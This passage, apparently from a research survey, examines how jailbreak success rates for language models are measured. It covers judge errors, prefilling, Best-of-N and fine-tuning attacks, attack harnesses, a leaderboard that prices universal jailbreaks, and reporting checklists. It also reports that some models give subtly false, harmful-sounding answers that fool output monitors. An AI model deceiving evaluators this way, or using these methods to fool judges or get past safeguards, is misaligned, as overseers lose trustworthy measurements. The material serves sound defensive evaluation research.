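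Error rates need a stated denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how language and tense affect refusals, checked 270 of its judge's verdicts by hand and reports 94.4% precision and a false negative rate of 9.6%. That rate divides the 26 harmful answers the judge missed by all 270 answers. About 195 of the answers were harmful, so the judge missed roughly 13% of them. The study rightly treats its ASRs as lower bounds.

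A judge's precision measured on an undefended model does not apply to a defended one, because a successful defense leaves fewer harmful answers for the judge to find. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents a jailbreak method, tested its judge on 300 labeled conversations and estimated that the judge flags 12% of harmless answers and misses 15% of harmful ones. If these rates stay constant and the true ASR is $p$, the measured ASR is $0.85p+0.12(1-p)$.

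| True ASR | 0% | 5% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported ASR | 12% | 16% | 49% | 78% |
| Precision | 0 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

A defense that cut the true ASR from 50% to 5% would appear to cut it from 49% to 16%. A researcher who corrected both figures using the judge's precision on the undefended model would report about 14% for the defended one, nearly three times the true rate. *ATTCK-R* reports an error of about 2.5 points either way in its ASR, but under the formula this holds only when the true ASR is between about 35% and 54%. In practice, error rates change with the type of answer, and a model that refuses plainly would produce fewer false alarms than the table implies. Correcting a defended model's ASR therefore requires labeling that model's own answers.

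### Errors that safety training can cause

Schwinn and colleagues did not test any defended models, and they warn that circuit breakers might make judges even less reliable. Training for deep alignment produces answers that ordinary models seldom write, and judges can mistake harmful ones for harmless or harmless ones for harmful.

Circuit breakers often make a model produce gibberish. A keyword check finds no refusal in it and records a successful attack, which makes the defense look worse than it is. A judge can also make the defense look better than it is by counting a garbled answer as a failed attack when the model wrote something harmful before the garbling began. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports a 67% ASR for its strongest attack on Cygnet, the commercial model with circuit breakers. About 90% of the answers its judge marked harmful contained Cygnet's message that the model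 had been cut off, but the researchers found harmful information before the message. A judge that counted every answer with this message as a blocked attack would have removed about 90% of those successes.

When a test prefills the start of an answer to see whether the model recovers, a judge that reads the whole answer may flag the attacker's words even though the model recovered at once. A judge that reads only the model's continuation avoids this mistake, so papers need to state which text the judge was given. If the model writes three harmful paragraphs before it refuses, a check for refusal keywords in the whole answer will wrongly count it as a successful defense.

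A refusal that comes before harmful text can also mislead judges. Mazeika and colleagues include such answers in a short qualifying test for judges, along with random harmless paragraphs and answers to unrelated harmful requests, and found that many earlier classifiers handled these cases badly. In Gao's experiment, adding one refusal sentence to answers that a judge had correctly flagged reversed 39% to 88% of general-purpose models' verdicts, but only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. Lyu and colleagues' attack on prefix recovery produces answers in which harmful text follows part of a refusal, so a weak judge could make a model look robust to that attack when it is not.

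False answers are the hardest case for harmfulness judges. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are subtly wrong or otherwise harmless in practice. These answers fooled every output-based monitor they tested. Models in the same family varied unpredictably in whether they did this, and more capable models did it more convincingly.

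Such answers raise the measured ASR and make a model look less safe than it is in terms of real-world harm. They also expose a weakness in counting clear attempts, because the HarmBench criterion counts the broken keystroke program as a successful attack whether the model made a mistake while trying to help or sabotaged the code.

| Answer | Rule that misreads it | Effect on reported robustness |
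|---|---|---|
| Garbled text with nothing harmful | No refusal keyword means success | Too low |
| Harmful text, then a cut-off message | A cut-off message means the attack failed | Too high |
| Attacker's opening, then an immediate refusal | The judge reads the attacker's opening as well | Too low |
| Model's own harmful text, then a refusal | Any refusal keyword means the attack failed | Too high |
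| Fluent but false instructions | A clear attempt means success | Too low, if the attacker needs correct instructions |

*Training with Honeypots* (Pandey, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety method that trains a model to prefer harmless nonsense if an attack gets through. In one example, an answer about writing hate mail recommends invisible stamps and posting the letter to the wind. StrongREJECT, HarmBench and two other judges rated the answer harmful, but a person did not. On Qwen3-8B, the training slightly lowered the ordinary ASR, and people also found the remaining answers less usable, which an automated ASR alone would not measure.

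*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) proposes a defense that returns harmless text designed to convince the attacker's own judge that the attack succeeded, so an automated attack may stop with nothing useful. The defense depends on the attacker trusting an automated judge. An attacker who knows about the defense and reads the answers would keep trying.

### Attacks that optimize against the judge

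An attack can raise its ASR by exploiting the judge's mistakes, without making the model's answers more harmful. Best-of-N can do this by accident because false positives accumulate over repeated samples, as they could over the 96 abliteration variants. Best-of-N Jailbreaking reports that its GPT-4o judge wrongly flagged answers that restated the request, gave too little detail or tried to decipher a scrambled prompt. To reduce these errors, it excluded answers that barely differed from the request, had 50 words or fewer, or contained certain telltale phrases. These filters catch only the kinds of false positive that someone has already noticed.

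The precision correction may understate the ASR of Best-of-N, however, because it estimates the success rate of an attacker who stops at the first flagged answer. A patient attacker who reads that answer and finds it useless can keep sampling, so their ASR could be much higher than the corrected figure.

Other attacks use the judge directly. The version of GCG that Schwinn and colleagues tested rewards prompts whose answers a judge rates as harmful. Human ratings of harm did not clearly rise as this attack or the others progressed, which would fit an optimizer that raises the judge's scores without making answers more harmful. As the team acknowledges, this evidence is weak because every labeled answer had already passed the StrongREJECT filter, so even the early ones were quite harmful.

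Dedicated classifiers are also vulnerable to this pressure. With access to the HarmBench classifier's weights, Gao reversed its verdict on 21 of 30 clearly harmful answers within 50 optimization steps. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RobustJudge, a broader test with 15 attacks on language-model judges and eight defenses. The attacker could change only the text under review. Many attacks raised the scores of deliberately poor answers, and no defense was best on robustness, accuracy and cost at once. The tasks were translation, coding, reasoning and similar work, so the results suggest a general weakness but do not give error rates for harmfulness judges.

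Defenses can have the same problem. If a team uses a judge to choose training data or settings and then reports the final ASR from the same judge, the model may have learned what that judge misses. Mazeika and colleagues found several papers that evaluated an attack with the same metric it had optimized, and they recommend using a judge that was not used in development.

### Reducing judge error

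Adding more judges helps less than it might seem, because agreement between judges often reflects a shared mistake. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. In one case, a judge's accuracy fell to 17% on answers that all the other judges had got wrong.

They had more success with two other changes. The first was to keep only the requests that judges handle consistently. On the 41 easiest of the 100 requests, average accuracy rose to 70%, from 57% according to the text or 53% according to a figure caption. However, this leaves the harms that are hardest to judge out of the test. The second was to collect several flagged answers per request. If each has a 22% chance of being truly harmful, ten independent answers include at least one harmful one about 92% of the time. Answers to the same request are not really independent, though,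 and a judge that misunderstands a request may be wrong about all ten.

A stricter scoring rule can reduce false alarms but miss more harmful answers. *RASET* (2026), a study of attacks on models that route text through specialized components, compared several scoring rules with human labels on 150 answers. Requiring a quality grade of at least 4 out of 5 matched the human labels best. Requiring a 5 eliminated false alarms but rejected harmful answers that lacked some detail. Qi and colleagues count only the top grade in their tests of prefix recovery, so their low ASRs may exclude some partly useful answers, although they used a different rubric.

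Gao recommends measuring precision and recall on a labeled sample of the same data and testing the judge with an attack that leaves the harmful text unchanged. The sample must include answers that the judge passed as safe. Suppose a judge flags 400 of 10,000 answers, and people confirm that 200 are harmful. If 1% of the other 9,600 are also harmful, the judge has missed 96, and its recall is 68%. Reading 300 unflagged answers and finding nothing harmful would rule out a rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but the judge could still have missed those 96.

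Human labels have errors too. In Gao's check of altered answers, an added refusal sentence twice misled a human annotator. People without expert knowledge may also miss a false step in technical instructions. Panfilov and colleagues found that simple classifiers applied to a model's activations could reliably detect its deliberately false answers, but this requires access to the model's internals. Testers who have only a chat window can use questions with verifiable answers and check the facts in a sample of flagged answers. Souly and colleagues selected such questions, limiting them to ones that someone with internet access could research within an hour.

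## Reporting checklists and shared attack harnesses

Measuring a judge's errors makes an ASR more accurate, but readers still need to know which attacker the ASR applies to. Researchers have proposed three ways to make that information routine. A checklist lists what a paper must state. A harness is shared software that runs the same attacks, budgets and judges on many defenses. A leaderboard publishes ranked results from such tests. None of these replaces the others, because researchers can complete a checklist honestly after running a weak attack, and a harness can run strong attacks that have little to do with the claims made for a particular defense.

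### Describing the attacker in three entries

One very short checklist comes from research on a different problem. In distillation, someone trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger one and so copies abilities that were expensive to develop. Some defenses distort the larger model's answers slightly so that students learn less from them. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, propose that every paper on such a defense state three things about the attacker:

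- the query budget $Q$, or how many calls the attacker can make to the model;
- the data budget $D$, or how many different prompts the attacker has;
- the interface profile $P$, which covers what the attacker can send (including the start of the answer), what the provider does to the answer, and what comes back.

They count anything the attacker does on their own computer as free, because the provider cannot limit it.

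Libon and colleagues re-tested a published defense, antidistillation sampling, to show that these entries matter. They kept the original models and 5,231 math problems and changed only the attacker.

| Attacker | Effect on the student model |
|---|---|
| One query per problem, answers used as they come (the original test) | Loses about 40% of its accuracy |
| Same queries, but deletes repeated passages before training | Recovers much of the loss |
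| At least twice as many queries as problems | Recovers nearly all of it at the three weakest of five defense settings |
| Can also fix the first word of each answer | Gains about 5 more points, and recovers nearly all of the loss at every setting with a larger query budget |

The attacker in the second row has the same access and budget as in the original test but uses them better, so a complete description of the attacker would not have exposed the problem. It would have done so for the last two rows, because readers could have seen that the paper assumed one query per problem and no prefilling. Prefilling is realistic to vary, since DeepSeek's API offers it and Anthropic offered it for models before Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

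Libon and colleagues also suggest basing $Q$ on how many tries honest customers need to get a correct answer, since the defense makes their answers worse too. If they need two tries on average, an attacker should get at least $Q=2D$. A stronger distortion therefore gives the attacker a larger budget.

The separation of $Q$ from $D$ would carry over well to prefix recovery, where an attacker can write many different openings or sample many answers to one opening. But the description has no entry for what the attacker knows about the defense or for how to judge success, although the researchers who proposed it urge others to test attackers who adapt. It also assumes that a provider controls access, so for an open-weight model, $P$ would have to include the weights and $Q$ would be unlimited.

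### How shared harnesses developed

HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, combined a set of harmful requests with standard attacks and a judge. JailbreakBench, from the same year, added a public leaderboard and an archive of the prompts used for each result. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reproduces part of that leaderboard, which has columns for the threat model, the average number of queries and the attack success rate.

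One of its entries shows that a correctly reported ASR can be a poor measure of a defense. The entry lists 0% for the AIM attack on Llama-2-7B behind a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. AIM is a role-play prompt that had long circulated online. It is written in fluent English, so the filter probably didn't block it, and the model may have refused on its own. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, AIM succeeded on only 5% of requests against a Llama-2 model with no added defense.

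Later harnesses deal with faults in the attack software itself. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) provides 12 attacks and 13 judges and records queries, time and computation, with separate totals for finding an attack prompt and for sampling answers to it. It also corrects errors in how existing code splits text into tokens and marks the end of a turn. The corrections raised GCG's ASR by up to 28% with the same model, requests and algorithm. Some corrections make attacks harder, because older code accepted token sequences that nobody could produce by typing text. This problem affected 94% of 3,000 GCG runs. Qi and colleagues' suffix attacks on the recovery-trained model also used GCG, so the ASR they measured depends partly on which code they ran.

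*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) aims to shorten the delay between a new attack and its inclusion in a harness. Its AI agents read a paper and write a working version of the attack in 28 minutes on average. Across 30 attacks, the mean difference from the published ASR was +0.26 points, but this average is small because errors in both directions cancel out. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20. The system makes a second attempt only when its ASR falls more than 10 points short of the published one, which pushes the average up.

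*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* gives the clearest comparison of defenses under equal conditions, testing 15 defenses against 19 attacks. In each attempt, the attacker can send only a single prompt and see only the text that comes back. Query budgets range from 5 for simple templates to 80 for attacks written by a language model, and a baseline of plain requests gets the same budget as the attack. Against GPT-4o, three well-known persona prompts never succeeded in five tries, while asking plainly five times worked on 7% of requests.

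No single defense came out best. The strongest combination of defenses the study recommends lowered the attack success rate by 97.4% on average, but it also lowered the model's score for ordinary helpfulness by 9.2%. However, the study chose its five test attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and it acknowledges that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defense.

### TamperBench

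None of the comparisons above tests an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench in February 2026 to test this kind of attacker. They point out that defense papers use measurements that barely overlap. For example, the TAR paper measured general ability with MMLU, while the circuit breakers paper used a different collection of tests.

The TamperBench attacker has the weights and may use any of nine attacks. Eight fine-tune the model, on harmful data or on harmless data that might weaken refusals by accident, and the ninth optimizes the input embeddings. For each attack and model, the software tries 40 settings, such as different learning rates, and keeps the most harmful result among those that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by no more than 10%. Without that limit, one attacked Qwen3-8B model's score fell from 59%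 to 18%.

The first experiment covered 21 open-weight models, five of them versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defense built in. On every model, at least one attack raised the average StrongREJECT score above 0.74 out of 1. Jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful examples written in the style of a jailbreak, was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models.

Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three models. Four of them (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) ended within 0.04 of the undefended model's average harmfulness score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. TAR had looked better in the first experiment, where the model from its original developers had a worst score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But that model scored only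 about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one. TamperBench measures the 10% limit from each model's own starting point, so the harmfulness score doesn't reflect damage a defense did before the attack and has to be read alongside the MMLU-Pro score.

TamperBench's search over settings is a much stronger test than a single run with default settings, which matters because small changes in settings had overturned the original results for RepNoise and TAR. The search doesn't make the attacks adaptive, since it never changes the attacker's objective to suit a defense. The reported attacks also leave out prefilling and abliteration, which Kuo and colleagues used against TAR and SEAM. Most of the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, but models with 32 and 70 billion were about as vulnerable in smaller trials.

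### A price for a reusable jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, ranks closed models by how much it costs to break them. The July 2026 edition covers requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. It calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the 72 test requests in one of these areas.

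The team collected 67 published or adapted jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,000 random variants, plus 500 that an experienced red teamer chose by hand. They tested each variant on 8 requests per area, then on 24 if it succeeded on at least half, and on the full 72 if it again succeeded on at least half.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
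|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The cost estimate assumes an attacker who tests variants in random order, screens each on a few requests, and pays for a full test only if the variant passes the screen. In simplified notation,

$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\times\big[K_1+\bar s\,(K-K_1)\big]\times\frac{V}{W}\times R.$$

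Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one try, $K_1=8$ is the size of the screen, $K=103$ is the size of the full test, and $\bar s$ is the average chance of passing the screen. $V$ is the number of variants in the pool and $W$ is the number expected to pass both stages. $R$ is at least 1 and grows when the successful variants are near-copies of each other, because a random search is less likely to find a single cluster than the same number of unrelated jailbreaks.

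If a try costs $0.05 and one variant in ten passes the screen, testing a variant takes 17.5 tries on average and costs about $0.88. If 20 of 1,000 variants work, the attacker tests about 50 of them and spends $44, or $88 if $R$ is 2.

If no variant works, $W$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then set $W$ to 3, because finding no working variant in a large sample is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with an expected count of up to three. The resulting $14,200 is a lower limit for someone searching this pool at random with FAR.AI's tools, and it assumes that a working variant exists. It excludes attacks that revise themselves after each reply, which can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Timm and colleagues left these attacks for a later version because they cost more to run. The limit is the same for all four models, even though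 the formula includes each model's own price per try, so it cannot rank the two models that resisted every variant.

The absolute costs depend heavily on the assumed attacker. For chemical weapons and Grok 4.5, the estimated cost is $102 with screening and $719 without it. The models ranked in the same order at every setting the team tried.

Judge errors could matter more. The team checked its automated judges against human labels on 600 answers and found that they wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. In biology they missed 33%. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would be flagged on only 67% of them and would fail the 75% test. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, but this is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The judges can evidently recognize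 some successful jailbreaks, since ten of the expert's variants passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3.

The leaderboard comes with a "Minimal Standard", which a developer meets if no listed jailbreak, or easily found combination of them, can reliably obtain usable help in these areas. Timm and colleagues say that a developer who fails lacks state-of-the-art security, but that passing does not show a model is secure. They designed the standard for hosted models, whose scores reflect the company's filters as well as the model's training, so a model with shallow alignment and good filters could pass.

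### The proposals side by side

The table compares what each proposal requires of a paper or builds into its own tests. It also includes the consortium benchmark from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which measures how much more often a model gives unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests.

| Proposal | Access | Knowledge of the defense | Budget | Judge | Capability | Release |
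|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2019 checklist | Must be stated | Full knowledge assumed | All attack settings | Not needed for image labels | Accuracy without attack | Code and models |
| Libon and colleagues | Interface profile | No entry | Queries and prompts | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| TamperBench | Weights | Not used | 40 settings per attack | StrongREJECT | At most 10% lost in the attack | Public software |
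| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* | One prompt | Not used | Equal queries within each type of attack | HarmBench classifier | Helpfulness with the defense | Public code |
| AI Security Leaderboard | Hosted API | Not used | 1,500 variants, converted to dollars | Three automated scores, checked by people | Not measured | Attack details on request |
| MLCommons benchmark | One prompt | Not used | 12 attacks, 264 requests | Several models, calibrated on human labels | Not measured | Attack details for approved auditors |

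Only the 2019 checklist requires knowledge of the defense. Harnesses do not, because they compare defenses by treating them all alike, whereas an adaptive attack has to treat each one differently. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which test defenses severely but rank them poorly. A developer therefore needs a harness to compare a defense with others and a tailored attack to test whether it works.

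Capability means different things in different rows. TamperBench measures how much ability the model loses because of the attack, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* measures how much helpfulness the model loses because of the defense.

### Whether checklists change what researchers do

There is little evidence that checklists improve evaluations. Tramèr and colleagues found that adaptive testing had spread among image defenses, which could reflect the influence of the 2019 checklist. But the spread began a year before the checklist appeared, and many of the adaptive attacks were poor.

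Researchers also seem to follow the advice less when the subject changes. Libon and colleagues reviewed seven papers from 2025 and 2026 on distorting a model's answers to prevent distillation. All seven tested an attacker who queries each prompt once and trains on the results without further effort, a kind of test the 2019 checklist had warned against. One of them also let the attacker see token probabilities.

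Peer review has not filled the gap. Fang and colleagues, drawing on reproducibility studies, write that checklists and badges have helped but that ordinary review is still too slow and coarse to catch failures reliably. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist covering topics such as limitations, code, computing resources and statistical significance, but the 2025 version has no question about the attacker a defense was tested against. The FAR.AI and MLCommons standards are voluntary.

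*AdversariaLLM* reports that researchers have also made limited use of earlier shared frameworks and often write their own code for each paper. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often report that defenses resist tampering for thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defenses last for several hundred.

Explicit threat models have become common, at least in comparative studies. *SoK* (2026), a systematic comparison of jailbreaks, states its attacker's goals and access, and specifies that the attacker cannot fine-tune the model or prefill its answers. This is good reporting, and it shows readers that the results provide little evidence about prefix recovery or constrained fine-tuning, which address attacks the study excludes.

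### A threat-model statement for prefix recovery

The original prefix-recovery paper by Qi and colleagues reports more about its attacks than many later papers. Its prefilling result can serve as a test of what a one-page statement would add. The last column of the table lists what the published result leaves open.

| Item | What the paper provides | Left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Deeper alignment "can often meaningfully improve robustness against some common exploits" | Which attacker the claim covers |
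| Setting | Open-weight models, and hosted models that allow prefilling | Which of the two the defense is for |
| Goal | A harmful answer to any of 330 HEx-PHI requests | Nothing |
| Access | The start of the answer: up to 40 tokens in the main test, 160 in an appendix | Harmful text later in the answer, and direct edits to weights or activations |
| Knowledge | The attack makes no use of how recovery training works | An attack designed around the training |
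| Openings | One prepared harmful answer per request, from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo | Other styles of opening, and openings tailored to the defended model |
| Tries | ASR averaged over three runs | ASR for an attacker who samples many answers and keeps the worst |
| Judge | GPT-4, top score only | How often GPT-4 misjudges answers that turn from harmful text to a refusal |
| Capability | Small losses on general tests | Nothing, since prefilling does not change the weights |
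| Release | Public code | Nothing about the attack |

Filling in the first two blanks would take a sentence each. Sampling more answers would need only computing time, and checking the judge would need a few hundred human labels. The blank under knowledge would take the most work, because someone has to invent an attack and put real effort into it. If nobody has done so, the authors can still write "not tested", which is more useful than leaving it empty.

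Later researchers, such as Lyu and colleagues, have filled some of the blank cells. A claim limited to the filled cells would be roughly that, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, recovery training greatly reduces harmful answers to HEx-PHI requests when an attacker who does not adapt to the training prefills up to 40 tokens of a typical harmful answer. This is much narrower than claiming that the model is robust to prefilling, but another researcher could refute it with one experiment.

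### Objections and replies

When an attack harness is fixed, developers can train against its attacks, and the score then measures preparation for the test. Hossain and colleagues show how this might look in TamperBench, where they tuned the Booster defense against a deliberately weak attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, the harmfulness score after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but every version of the defense still scored at least 0.82 after the full-strength attack.

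Something similar may have happened in the MLCommons results. Three of the eight models gave unsafe answers less often under jailbreaks than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including errors by the judge and real robustness. Another is that the models had learned to refuse any request written in the style of a jailbreak, in which case a new style might get through.

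Benchmark developers can try to prevent overfitting to a fixed set of attacks by keeping the attacks secret or by changing them often. The MLCommons team does not publish its attacks, partly for this reason, and automated systems such as Jailbreak Foundry make frequent changes easier. Overfitting is less of a concern for the Minimal Standard because its developers want companies to train against the listed jailbreaks, and the standard claims only to measure whether a company has met a low bar. None of this makes testing with a fixed set of attacks equivalent to having someone study a particular defense.

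A checklist can be ticked without thought, an objection Carlini and colleagues raised to their own. The entry "adaptive attack: yes" would have been accurate for many image defenses that later failed. Entries that require specific facts, such as "forty settings per attack, best result kept," are harder to fill in carelessly and give a reviewer more information, and a blank is easy to see. But even a complete form can describe a badly built attack, as one for Mixup Inference could have done. Public code and weights are a better safeguard against this. Outside researchers ran the released code and models for RepNoise and TAR and found faults in the tests that no form would have revealed.

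One objection to publishing attacks is that it helps people misuse them. This objection is strongest for harnesses, since they turn scattered methods into software that anyone can run. To limit this risk, Timm and colleagues removed operational details from the public report and give the full version on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. They showed it to the companies before publication. The MLCommons team similarly keeps its evidence for approved auditors.

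When access is restricted, most readers must trust the testers. To interpret an ASR, readers need to know the attacker's access, knowledge and number of tries, as well as the judge and its error rates. These details are rarely dangerous to publish, so a paper can report them in full. It can give the prompts, which an attacker would need, to a few outside testers, provided that those testers are free to report that the defense failed.
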